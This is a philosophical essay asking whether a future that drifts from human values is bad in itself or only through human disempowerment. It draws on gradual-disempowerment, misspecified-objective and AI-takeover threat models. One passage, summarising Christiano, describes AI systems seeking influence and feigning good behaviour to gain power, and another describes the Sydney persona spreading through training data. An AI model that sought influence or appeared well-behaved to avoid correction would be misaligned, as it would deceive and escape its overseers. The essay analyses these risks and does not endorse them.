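# Is a world that drifts away from human preferences bad in itself, or only because people lose control of it?

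## The question, and four imagined worlds that test it

Suppose that firms in some future economy hand their bookkeeping to AI systems because the systems cost less than clerks. Later they hand over purchasing, then hiring, then the choice of what to build. A firm that keeps people in charge is slower than its rivals and goes out of business. After a few generations, most of the land and electricity goes to machines that make parts for other machines and run calculations that no person can follow. The people who remain may live as comfortably as people do now. Nobody planned this result or voted for it, and nearly everyone who contributed to it had a good reason for what they did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy much like this one, where activity serves goals irrelevant to humans even while living standards hold up.

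This story raises the question of whether a world that moves away from human preferences is bad, and if so, why. It may be bad in itself, because it has so little to do with anything people care about. It may be bad only because people have lost control of it, and would be acceptable if they could still change it. Or it may not be bad at all, however strange it is, so long as whoever lives there lives well.

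The question belongs to the theory of value, the part of ethics that deals with which outcomes are good or bad. Talk of "losing control of the future" tends to blur it by combining two worries, either of which could come true without the other. Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement) and doubts that humanity ever controlled its future, separates the worry that the outcome will be worse from the worry that people will have less freedom to choose it.

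### What the words mean

Drift here means a growing gap between how the world is and what a stated group of people want or value, where no one intended the gap. The group matters, because the same change can widen the gap for some people and close it for others. A devout villager of the year 1300 would probably find a modern secular city appalling, and few of the city's residents would trade places with him. A gap can also open from either side. Sometimes the world changes while people's wants stay put. Sometimes the wants and values themselves change, in people or in their successors, and that is value drift. (A successor is whoever shapes the future after present humans, whether a descendant or an AI system.)

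The words "no one intended" exclude the dictator who remakes a country to his own taste. Drift usually comes from undirected optimisation, which is strong selection or goal-seeking by markets, institutions, evolution or machines towards a result that no one chose as a whole. For example, if enough shoppers choose a cheaper loaf, the village bakery will close, even though none of them chose to close it.

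Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and their society. It often accompanies drift, but each can occur without the other. People under a ruler who happens to share all their preferences have no power but see no drift, and a free electorate can gradually vote its way to a country that its great-grandparents would have hated.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what someone wants or values, and one has to specify whether that someone is the system's user or people in general. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to economies and states, and they leave open whether a system that satisfies human wants is also ethical or just.

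A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A child is one, and on most views so is a dog, but a company is not, however large or cleverly organised. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) points out that people value corporations and states only as far as they serve human needs, and shut them down without guilt when they benefit no creature that can feel. If that is the right attitude to a company staffed by people, it may also be right for an immensely complex economy of machines, provided nothing in it has experiences.

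The argument relies mostly on two further distinctions. The first is between the ways a thing can be bad, which a rotten tooth illustrates. The pain is bad in itself, apart from any further effect. The decay is bad because it causes the pain. The dark spot on the X-ray is only a sign of the decay, and wiping it off the film would not help the patient. Drift might be bad in itself, like the pain. It might be bad because of its effects, like the decay, if a world that takes no account of human wants ends up starving people. Or, like the spot, it might only be a sign of the real problem, which is that institutions no longer answer to anyone.

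In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) noted that a thing that is bad in itself is bad in every instance, whereas a thing with bad effects in some circumstances may have good ones in others. So if drift is bad in itself, it must count against a world even where it does no damage, although other features of that world may outweigh it. One clear case of drift that is in no way regrettable would refute the claim that drift is bad in itself.

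The other distinction is between a harm and a bad outcome. A harm is bad for a particular being, as when a factory poisons a well and harms the people who drink from it. An outcome can arguably be bad even if no one is worse off. If people gradually stopped having children and the last of them died content, it would be hard to name a victim, but many would still call the result a loss. It is also hard to name a victim of slow drift, because the people of today will be dead by the time the world has become one they would find alien.

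### Futures that survive and still go wrong

Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future, have long accepted that a civilisation could survive and still fail. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts these threats into four classes. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity never reaches the more advanced condition that Bostrom calls posthumanity. A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only an extremely narrow range of what was possible and desirable, for instance because one selfish mind designed it. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then gradually and irreversibly evolves until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in traces.

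The whimper is the class closest to drift, and the erosion of core values by evolution is one of the two whimpers that Bostrom considered significant (the other is slow conquest by aliens). He classed Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are content because the state has bred and drugged them to be, as a crunch. His reason was that such a government would limit further development, not that its citizens were content.

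In *The precipice*, a book on existential risk, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, most inhabitants want a desired dystopia, some want an enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and none want an undesired dystopia.

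A world can last even if nobody wants it. The entry uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them, because the others would kill the first person to stop. Obeying is sensible for each person but terrible for all of them together. The inhabitants' preferences haven't changed and their world fails to satisfy them, so this kind of drift is bad for them by their own standards.

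If most inhabitants of a desired dystopia want their world, the reason for calling it a dystopia depends on the moral theory. The EA Forum entry gives two examples. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might call a world dystopian if it permanently ruled out something far better, even if everyone in it lived as well as the luckiest people in today's richest countries. Someone whose ethics centres on preventing suffering might see no catastrophe in a world with no conscious beings. Bostrom similarly conceded in 2002 that we cannot tell which futures count as shrieks without knowing what is desirable. These schemes therefore depend on answers to much of what is in dispute about drift. Imagined worlds are a better tool because they let us change a single feature and check whether our verdict changes too.

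### The four worlds

The empty economy comes from a scenario that Bostrom called the Mindless Outsourcers. It begins with uploads, people whose minds run on computers. To save effort, an upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, then an executive module to run its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are outcompeted. The resulting economy may be more intelligent and complex than anything on Earth today, yet contain no being whose welfare matters. Bostrom thought that replacing biological humans with machines would not be a disaster in itself if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

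In the caretaker world, AI systems give people what they want, but people have no say. Since many people want a say, it is best to suppose that this is the only wish left unmet.

The strange heirs are conscious, flourishing successors who run their world by values that present humans would not recognise. Their art, loyalties and ambitions would mean nothing to people today.

The contented descendants are human. They vote and own everything, as people in a prosperous democracy do now. But undirected optimisation has shaped their wants over many generations, and they are content with lives that people today would find empty.

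| World | Do humans hold power? | Does the world match present human values? | Does it contain minds with good lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty economy | No | No | No |
| The caretaker world | No | Yes, apart from the wish to have a say | Yes |
| The strange heirs | No | No | Yes |
| The contented descendants | Yes | No | Disputed: they are content, but present people would find their lives empty |

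The last column is about good lives, not just minds, because beings could be conscious and still lack nearly everything that makes consciousness worth having. In All-Work-And-No-Fun, another of Bostrom's scenarios from 2004, competition leaves conscious workers who do nothing but repetitive, high-intensity drudgery, with no humour, friendship, games or love. That world would fall somewhere between the empty economy and the strange heirs.

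We can isolate the role of control by comparing the caretaker world with an equally good world that people run for themselves. Food, friendships, music and length of life are the same in both, and the only difference is who decides. Anyone who still prefers the human-run world thinks control matters beyond the comforts it secures, while someone indifferent between the two thinks control is only useful for securing those comforts.

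The main difference between the strange heirs and the caretaker world is how alien they are. Humans hold no power in either, and both are full of good lives, but only the caretaker world looks the way present people would want. The heirs also govern themselves, unlike the people under the caretakers, so a reader who values self-government by anyone, human or not, will find something to admire among the heirs that has nothing to do with their strangeness. In addition, the heirs' world may have no humans in it, while the caretaker world does. Some of the arguments for human values are really arguments for human beings, and comparing these worlds cannot separate the two unless one adds that some humans live happily among the heirs.

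The empty economy and the strange heirs are both alien and outside human control, but only the heirs are conscious. If the empty economy no longer seems horrifying once one imagines its machines as conscious and thriving, then the horror was about the absence of minds, and drift mattered only because it led to that absence.

The case of the contented descendants tests the idea that only control matters. They hold the vote and the property. If their world is still bad, either drift is bad even without disempowerment, or people whose wants come from undirected optimisation were never in control in the sense that counts.

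All of these comparisons leave out how the worlds came about. Some people will care more about that than about the result. For them, the right test compares two histories that both end with the strange heirs in charge. In one, people deliberate for a century and knowingly hand the world over. In the other, the heirs take over through competition while nobody is paying attention.

### Whether one factor can be isolated at all

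Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a contrast argument, and it faces a standing objection. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, retells the most famous example, which James Rachels published in 1975. One man drowns his young cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds the boy already drowning, and stands by while he dies. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in this example, and therefore none in euthanasia. Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the step from this example to euthanasia. That step works only if each factor adds the same amount to every case, regardless of the other factors, and nothing guarantees that.

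Moore had given the underlying reason in 1903. He argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called wholes of this sort organic. A beautiful object that no one perceives has little or no value. Bare consciousness has little value too, since people are conscious of all sorts of dull things. Yet he thought that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) gives a simpler example, in which an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful.

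Moore also distinguished a necessary part of a good thing from a means to it, though the two are easy to confuse. If the good thing could somehow exist without the means, removing the means would lose nothing of value, whereas removing a necessary part destroys the good thing, even if the part had no value alone. Human control could be a necessary part in this sense. It might be worthless in isolation and still be part of people having made something of their own lives, which no caretaker could supply.

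The difficulty can be put in symbols. Write v for the value of a state of affairs, C for "people hold power" and W for "people's wants are their own". Someone could reasonably hold both of these:

v(C and W) > v(not-C and W)

v(C and not-W) = v(not-C and not-W)

On this view, control has value when people's wants are their own, but not when undirected optimisation has produced them. Comparing the caretaker world with the human-run world would then correctly show that control matters in those cases. It would be Kagan's fallacy to conclude that control also redeems the world of the contented descendants.

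In one reply that Heathwood describes, defenders of simple addition deny that the parts have value on their own. On this view, "someone is pleased" is too incomplete a description to have any value unless it includes what the person is pleased about, so pleasure in another's pain is not a good thing made bad by being combined with something else.

Brown argues that the usual counterexamples defeat only a careless form of additivity, on which v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y). That formula is hopeless anyway. Put X in place of Y, and since "X and X" is just X, it follows that v(X) = 2v(X), so everything has a value of zero. The mistake is to count twice whatever X and Y have in common. Brown's repaired version adds to the value of X only the part of Y that does not overlap with it:

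v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

This is coherent, and it allows a factor to matter in one setting and not in another. But that flexibility makes additivity compatible with nearly any ranking of whole worlds, including the one written in symbols above, so Brown's defense of additivity does not restore the contrast argument.

The four worlds are still useful. Kagan's objection doesn't undermine the judgement that the caretaker world is worse than its human-run twin, because that judgement compares only those two worlds as wholes. Extending it to other worlds requires further argument, and a sensible precaution is to vary the same factor against more than one background. For example, control can be removed from a world of good lives and from a world of drudgery, and strangeness can be added with or without self-government.

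### Four answers

The boldest answer is that drift is bad in itself. Someone who holds this view should think the strange heirs' world is worse than the caretaker world, setting self-government aside, and should regret the contented descendants' world even though its people rule it.

A rival answer is that only the loss of control is bad. On this view, the caretaker world is worrying, but nothing is wrong with the world of the contented descendants unless the shaping of their wants was itself a loss of control.

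Another possible answer is that drift is bad only when it is unchosen. Drift is unintended by definition, but people can still choose to accept a change they didn't set out to make. Parents who raise a child to think freely, for example, may accept the child's decision to leave their church. On this answer, the same strange heirs could be a fine outcome or a dreadful one, depending on whether anyone with the standing to accept them did so.

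The last answer is that drift need not be bad. On this view, a world's value depends on whether it contains minds and how well their lives go, so the empty economy is a disaster and the strange heirs may be a triumph. The contented descendants are the hard case, because we must first decide whether a life is good when the person living it is satisfied but almost everyone alive today would call it empty.

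## How optimisation that nobody directs changes a world

Several processes could produce drift. A system can optimise for a measure that leaves out part of what people value. Competition can eliminate those who spend resources on things they enjoy. An institution that served people because it needed them can stop needing them. All of these already happen on a small scale, but people disagree about how far they would go once machines do most of the work.

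### Goods that the measure leaves out

A police force under pressure to reduce reported crime can catch more burglars or make burglaries harder to report. Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when aiming at an incomplete measure leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

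In one model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine receives a score that depends on only some of these features. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The machine raises its score step by step, as far as the resources allow, and the features left out of the score have no effect on what it does.

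Their illustration is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the score because the others are hard to measure. As the machine raises the score, the true value of the site rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it began. This happens whichever two features the designers measure.

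If the machine's optimisation settles down, every unmeasured good ends at its lowest possible level. While any of them is above that level, the machine can turn a little of it into a measured good and score higher, so it hasn't finished.

A small example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Four goods share a budget of 100, and the value of each is the square root of the amount, so that the first units of a good matter more than later ones:

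true value = √a + √b + √c + √d, where a + b + c + d = 100

The best split is 25 of each, which gives a true value of 20. A machine that maximises only √a + √b moves resources out of the two unmeasured goods until they have none left.

| Amount of each measured good | Amount of each unmeasured good | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.0 | 19.9 |
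| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 45 | 5 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured score rises all the way down the table while the true value falls. Taking the first five units from each unmeasured good lowers the true value by only a tenth of a point, so someone who checked early would find little wrong. Taking the last unit lowers it by almost two points.

The early results can even be good. If the split starts at 5, 5, 45 and 45, with the measured goods in short supply, the true value rises from 17.9 to 20 before falling to 14.1. People who trusted the machine because of its record would have had real evidence for that trust for the first half of the process.

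The loss in this example is limited because the amounts cannot go below zero and having none of a good is worth zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved the stronger result that true value can fall without limit. This happens if we replace the square roots with logarithms, which suit goods that people cannot do without. An even split is then worth 12.9. The total is 7.8 with one unit left of each unmeasured good, −1.4 with a hundredth of a unit, and −19.8 with a millionth.

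This stronger result needs several assumptions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which happens if, for example, each extra unit of a good is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses. At least one unmeasured good must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. The machine must also carry on to the end with a score that nobody changes. The theorem doesn't support the even stronger claim that a future missing any one part of human values would be worth almost nothing, because it covers only goods that compete for resources under a fixed score.

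Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two repairs. The first is to have the machine leave every unmeasured good exactly as it found it. Any gain in the score would then be a real gain, but the machine would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to let the person replace the score at regular intervals or switch the machine off. If the machine may waste resources, using up a great deal of an unmeasured good for a tiny gain, the safest course is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, the person can do better by always having the score measure the goods that matter most at the moment. With four goods starting at 5, 5, 45 and 45, the person would have it measure the two scarce goods until the split is even, then switch the machine off.

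This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere when they change its score. The protection against drift is therefore a form of control, because people can stop the drift before it reaches the last rows of the table only while they can still change the score.

A score can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that partly rewards a means as if it were an end. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but an agent that heads for it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at the intermediate step repeatedly collects a twentieth of the large reward, and its average reward is higher, so it never moves on. Money, growth and influence are all useful for getting other things, and an economy that rewards them directly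 could get stuck in a similar way.

Applying these models to a whole society takes some stretching. In both models somebody writes the score, whereas no one wrote the rule that profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones close. The mathematics requires only that something keeps pushing the score up, wherever the score came from, though a market is a messier and less thorough optimiser than the machine in the model. But the lack of an author also makes the problem harder to fix. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimising power among the ways researchers have proposed to reduce the danger of badly specified objectives. No one is in a position to impose such a limit on an entire market, as an engineer can on a single machine.

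### Competition as a filter

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a process that needs no score. People spend part of their lives on things that produce nothing further, such as games, jokes, music and long dinners. Bostrom called such beings eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing, and asked what would happen if they had to compete with beings that put everything they had into surviving and multiplying.

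Compound growth can change a world without anyone directing it. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all it can and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other holds festivals and grows by 4 percent. After a century the festive group owns 28 percent of the total, and after five centuries it owns less than 1 percent. Nobody has attacked it or persuaded it to give up its festivals, and it is far richer than when it started, but its share is now too small to affect where the world goes. If land or energy then runs short, the other group can outbid it.

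Competition has not stopped people from telling jokes, but Bostrom argued that such habits may have survived because they helped people compete. A display of wit or skill that takes effort is hard to fake, so it can show a potential mate or ally that the performer has ability to spare. Future beings might have easier ways to prove the same thing, and the display would then use up resources for no competitive benefit. He concluded that under some conditions only globally coordinated control over evolution would help. That would require a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could, for instance, tax those devoted purely to growth and use the proceeds to support everyone else.

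Competition might not go on shaping values forever. A being that loves festivals might realise that they slow it down. It could postpone them, work as hard as its rivals for a thousand years, and then celebrate with the proceeds. If all sufficiently patient beings did this, competition would no longer favour one set of values over another, and the winners would eventually spend their wealth according to the values they started with.

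This plan works only if whoever collects the proceeds still loves festivals. Over a thousand years, a being of this sort would redesign itself many times, send out copies and build replacements. Checking that each of them has kept the original values takes effort, and some powerful designs will be too hard to check, so the being will have to leave them unused. A rival that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks and use those designs. Selection therefore still acts on the values of patient beings, partly by favouring those that care less about what their successors want.

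That pressure has a limit, because a being that didn't mind at all if its successors' values changed would leave few successors resembling itself. So selection probably favours moderate loyalty to the original values. How much loyalty it favours depends on the circumstances. Faithful copying might win in a stable environment, while recklessness might win where there are new territories or technologies to seize.

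People who expect values to escape competition altogether can argue that machines could preserve their values more easily than humans can. Human values change partly because people die and can't read each other's minds. An AI system that kept its goals in a separate component could leave that component fixed while improving everything else. But today's leading systems learn their behaviour from enormous amounts of data and have no such component, and it isn't clear that their successors will have one. A singleton could end competition between powers, but its own departments might still compete for budgets and influence.

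Even unending competition can lead different worlds to different outcomes. What succeeds depends largely on what everyone else is doing. Driving on the left, for example, works well only in a country where others do it. Several arrangements can each be stable, and a society's history affects which one it ends up in. Living things still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. So people today may be able to influence the values of the distant future, even if they cannot determine them.

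### Institutions that need people

The four goods in the worked example all compete with one another, but providing much of what people want today helps to produce other goods. A mine owner who cares only about coal still needs miners who are fed, rested and able to read a safety notice. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on this dependence. They think economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. They regard the dependence as more important than the steering, and as easy to miss because no one has lived in a society without it.

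People influence what the economy produces by spending the wages they earn. When they buy coffee, for example, their money pays farmers, shippers and baristas to supply it. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If machines do the work, the money no longer goes mainly to workers. Unless somebody redistributes it, people then have less say over what the economy produces.

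Firms would have strong reasons to make the change anyway. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also means dealing with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for machines. Expecting automation can bring it closer, because students and employers stop investing in skills that machines may soon make worthless. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues judged that automated systems had taken over only a small share of economic decisions, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics.

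They distinguish two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, like the festive group above. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities in an economy that looks wealthy, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making resource-intensive goods for such poor customers.

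In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's coauthors, described how the first could turn into the second. People might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling around them. Then some basic resource becomes scarce. A family living on an acre of land is now using space and energy that could run perhaps millions of virtual beings, and the rest of society comes to see the family as criminally selfish. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and admitted that people might go on collecting a small income from the machine economy forever.

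Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped to bring about public education and wider political rights. To show what happens when the need weakens, they cite rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. An AI-powered state might depend on its citizens even less, since it could collect its revenue from automated firms and its security forces would contain no one who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The comparison with oil is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that can manage without its citizens' taxes doesn't always become unresponsive to them.

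Until recently, ideas needed human minds to survive. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as variants that spread or die out, some useful to their hosts and others more like parasites. A custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it, which roughly limited the damage. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, and once they do most of this, an idea could spread widely while harming everyone who holds it. The paper's early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, a kind of selection that hasn't acted on human culture before.

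Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which a healthy institution could restrain a failing one can carry influence of any kind. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also leave people weaker in another way. If the state supports people whose jobs have gone, it protects them from the market, but they then depend on the state for their income and no longer help fund it. Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed public income would have reason to want one another silenced, since whatever one group wins by speaking up comes out of another group's share. He notes, however, that they could all gain by campaigning together for a larger total.

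Much of this appeared in a shorter form in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half is about measurable goals. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether you succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can do the two kinds of task. Christiano imagined companies that raise profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces that lower the number of complaints by suppressing them.

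Christiano expected people to keep correcting these measures for a while, much as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rewrites the score. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out, and they would hand that job to systems that also pursue something easy to measure. He thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer, and states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

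The second half of the essay applies selection to the training of AI. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. If people give more power to systems that seem well-behaved, the best strategy for a badly behaved system is to seem well-behaved too. Christiano thought this could lead to a sudden breakdown, in which many automated systems fail together during a crisis and people cannot recover.

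The two accounts make different assumptions about AI. Christiano described what would happen if developers failed at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every system faithfully followed its instructions, because the people giving them would still be under pressure to compete. The risk they describe would therefore remain even if the work that most alignment researchers do succeeded.

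### Whether people would let it happen

All of these scenarios require the drift to continue for a long time without anyone stopping it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks, while people who had lost the power to undo those harms would soon lose nearly all control. In either case, the period of drift would be short. Christiano accepted that it might look brief to an outsider. He also said that the middle of his range of predictions was a world where people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

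In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more general criticism. He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as a force acting on a passive society. Kulveit and colleagues' paper includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and none that slow the process down. Strikes, political movements, bans and open conflict hardly appear in the scenario, although they have accompanied past technological change.

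Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point in AI development after which everything is supposed to change. Gradual change could then branch, reverse or jump, and a forecast that extends present trends would miss this.

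The gradual scenarios do consider resistance, but they don't show that competitive pressure would overcome it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that those who resist will lose ground to those who don't. Duvenaud expects a great deal of protest, but he thinks that if a third of the population had no job and unlimited time to block roads, governments would restrict those people's freedom to survive politically. Competitive pressure hasn't always won. No single factory owner in the nineteenth century could easily afford to shorten the working day, but laws eventually shortened it for all of them at once. International rivalry makes a similar remedy harder for AI, though not impossible, since there is no world legislature.

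Jedlička's criticism concerns how likely a slow slide is, and does little to settle how bad one would be. More conflict would not necessarily mean less drift either, because two groups that fight over the future can easily end up with a compromise neither wanted, or with a ruined world.

### Two changes that arrive together

In nearly all of these accounts, drift and disempowerment cause each other. When people lose their wages, they have less influence over what the economy makes, so it makes less of what they want and more of what machines and their owners demand. Land and energy become more expensive, so people can afford less and lose more influence. The same cycle occurs in politics. A government that needs its citizens less listens to them less, and citizens with less influence find it harder to make the government need them.

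Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular culture that humans create. Nearly all of these measure who decides and give little information about whether the results suit people, so they can indicate drift only if drift and disempowerment occur together. In the caretaker world, all of these indicators could be at their worst while the shops were full of what people liked.

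The paper's value judgements show the same uncertainty about why losing control is bad. Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment in the economy an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards hold up, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. On culture, they grant that a world full of AI-made art and AI companions is not obviously bad in itself. They object that people would be less able to steer away from harmful ideas, which treats control as a form of protection.

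Wiblin asked Duvenaud whether gradual disempowerment would be bad for human beings or bad because the rest of the universe would go to waste. Duvenaud said they were "basically the same". He thought it would be very strange if people lost power by accident and the result was a future they would have endorsed. If people kept control, they could decide for themselves whether to create something better than humanity. Wiblin objected that if some things are valuable whether or not anyone believes it, machines might bring them about without human approval. Duvenaud agreed that this could happen but considered it a weird corner case.

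Duvenaud's answer may be right as practical advice. If drift and disempowerment nearly always occur together, a person who wants to prevent either has reason to resist both. But this doesn't settle whether drift is bad in itself or only because people lose control. That depends on how we judge cases where one occurs without the other, such as the caretaker world and the contented descendants.

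## What losing control means, and whether it is bad whatever follows

Most discussions of AI and loss of control are about whether people can constrain, correct or switch off AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start instead from people's own aims. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can get what they want without controlling it, as when they want the sun to rise, which it does anyway, or win the lottery, which takes luck.

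### Control for a person, a group and humanity

Control in this sense takes more than strength. An office manager who wants to keep a building at 20 degrees must be free to pick that temperature and to change it later. She needs a thermometer, a way to decide what to do when the reading drops, and a boiler powerful enough for winter. She also needs the tenants to want roughly the same temperature, because someone who props the windows open can keep the building cold however strong the boiler is. If any of these is missing, she loses control of the temperature, even if nobody else gains it. Similarly, if people flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges can no longer find out what happened, even though no machine has taken over the court.

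People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service staff with an AI system that it said did the work of 700 people. The system handled difficult cases badly, and Klarna's chief executive admitted the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. The company had lost control of how well it treated customers, but it could still notice the problem and try to fix it.

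When an individual controls something, the same person holds the goals and makes the decisions. A company or a state is made up of people with goals of their own, so it controls things only to the extent that it can get those people to work together. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity, by contrast, has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed procedure for pursuing them. Its goals emerge from interactions among billions of people. They treat humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and revise the goals that determine what future it gets. Agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases are among the few deliberate uses of that capacity. Such agreements are slow, which Chin and colleagues think may be an advantage because it gives people time to check that a new goal benefits them.

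People in the caretaker world have control over their daily lives. They can decide on a breakfast, for example, and get it. But they have no control over how their society works, because they would have no way to change it if they wanted to.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes ways people could lose power to AI systems. Having power over someone means being able to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. This need not disempower anyone. A good basketball coach, for example, has power over the players but uses it with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate. Incapacitation is the loss of a person's power to build a good life, for instance by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a whole, over the shape of civilisation.

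| World | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty economy | No one is left to dominate | No one is left to incapacitate | Yes |
| The caretaker world | Yes, if nobody can check the caretakers | No | Yes |
| The strange heirs | Possible, if humans live among them | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The contented descendants | No | Disputed | No |

Bales mostly leaves open whether these losses are bad. He says that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Most people who fear losing control of the future would hardly be reassured if one human ruled everyone else by whim, but under his definition of disenfranchisement, humanity would still be enfranchised because a human would be making the decisions.

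Some kinds of control are also worth losing. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. The
 claim to test is therefore the narrower one that something bad happens when people lose control over their own lives and their common affairs, even if everything else goes well.

### Whether there was any control to lose

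Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering ten thousand years ago, or that large states should arise, slavery should become common and disease should spread in crowded settlements. Garfinkel argues that people did not choose the modern world either, and barely understood it as it developed. As long as competition is strong or chance changes pile up, no generation really gets to choose the future, though a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had lasting influence. If he is right, people have never had the control over the future that some now worry about losing.

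Garfinkel doesn't dismiss the worry. He replaces it with three that he finds clearer:

- Even the most powerful people may come to have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. In the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in a simulation, people may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less control over their own lives.
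- Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may have a rare chance to take control, by coordinating well and making some decisions permanent, and may miss it.

These worries apply to different worlds. People under the caretakers are satisfied, apart from wanting a say, so the worry about dissatisfaction hardly applies to them. The contented descendants are satisfied and run their own affairs, so only the worry about a missed chance to take control could apply to their world. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the people who took control would have chosen a better future than the one that would have come anyway. Anyone who thinks control is good whatever follows has to reject that condition.

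All three could come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed for political reasons that better engineering would not have fixed.

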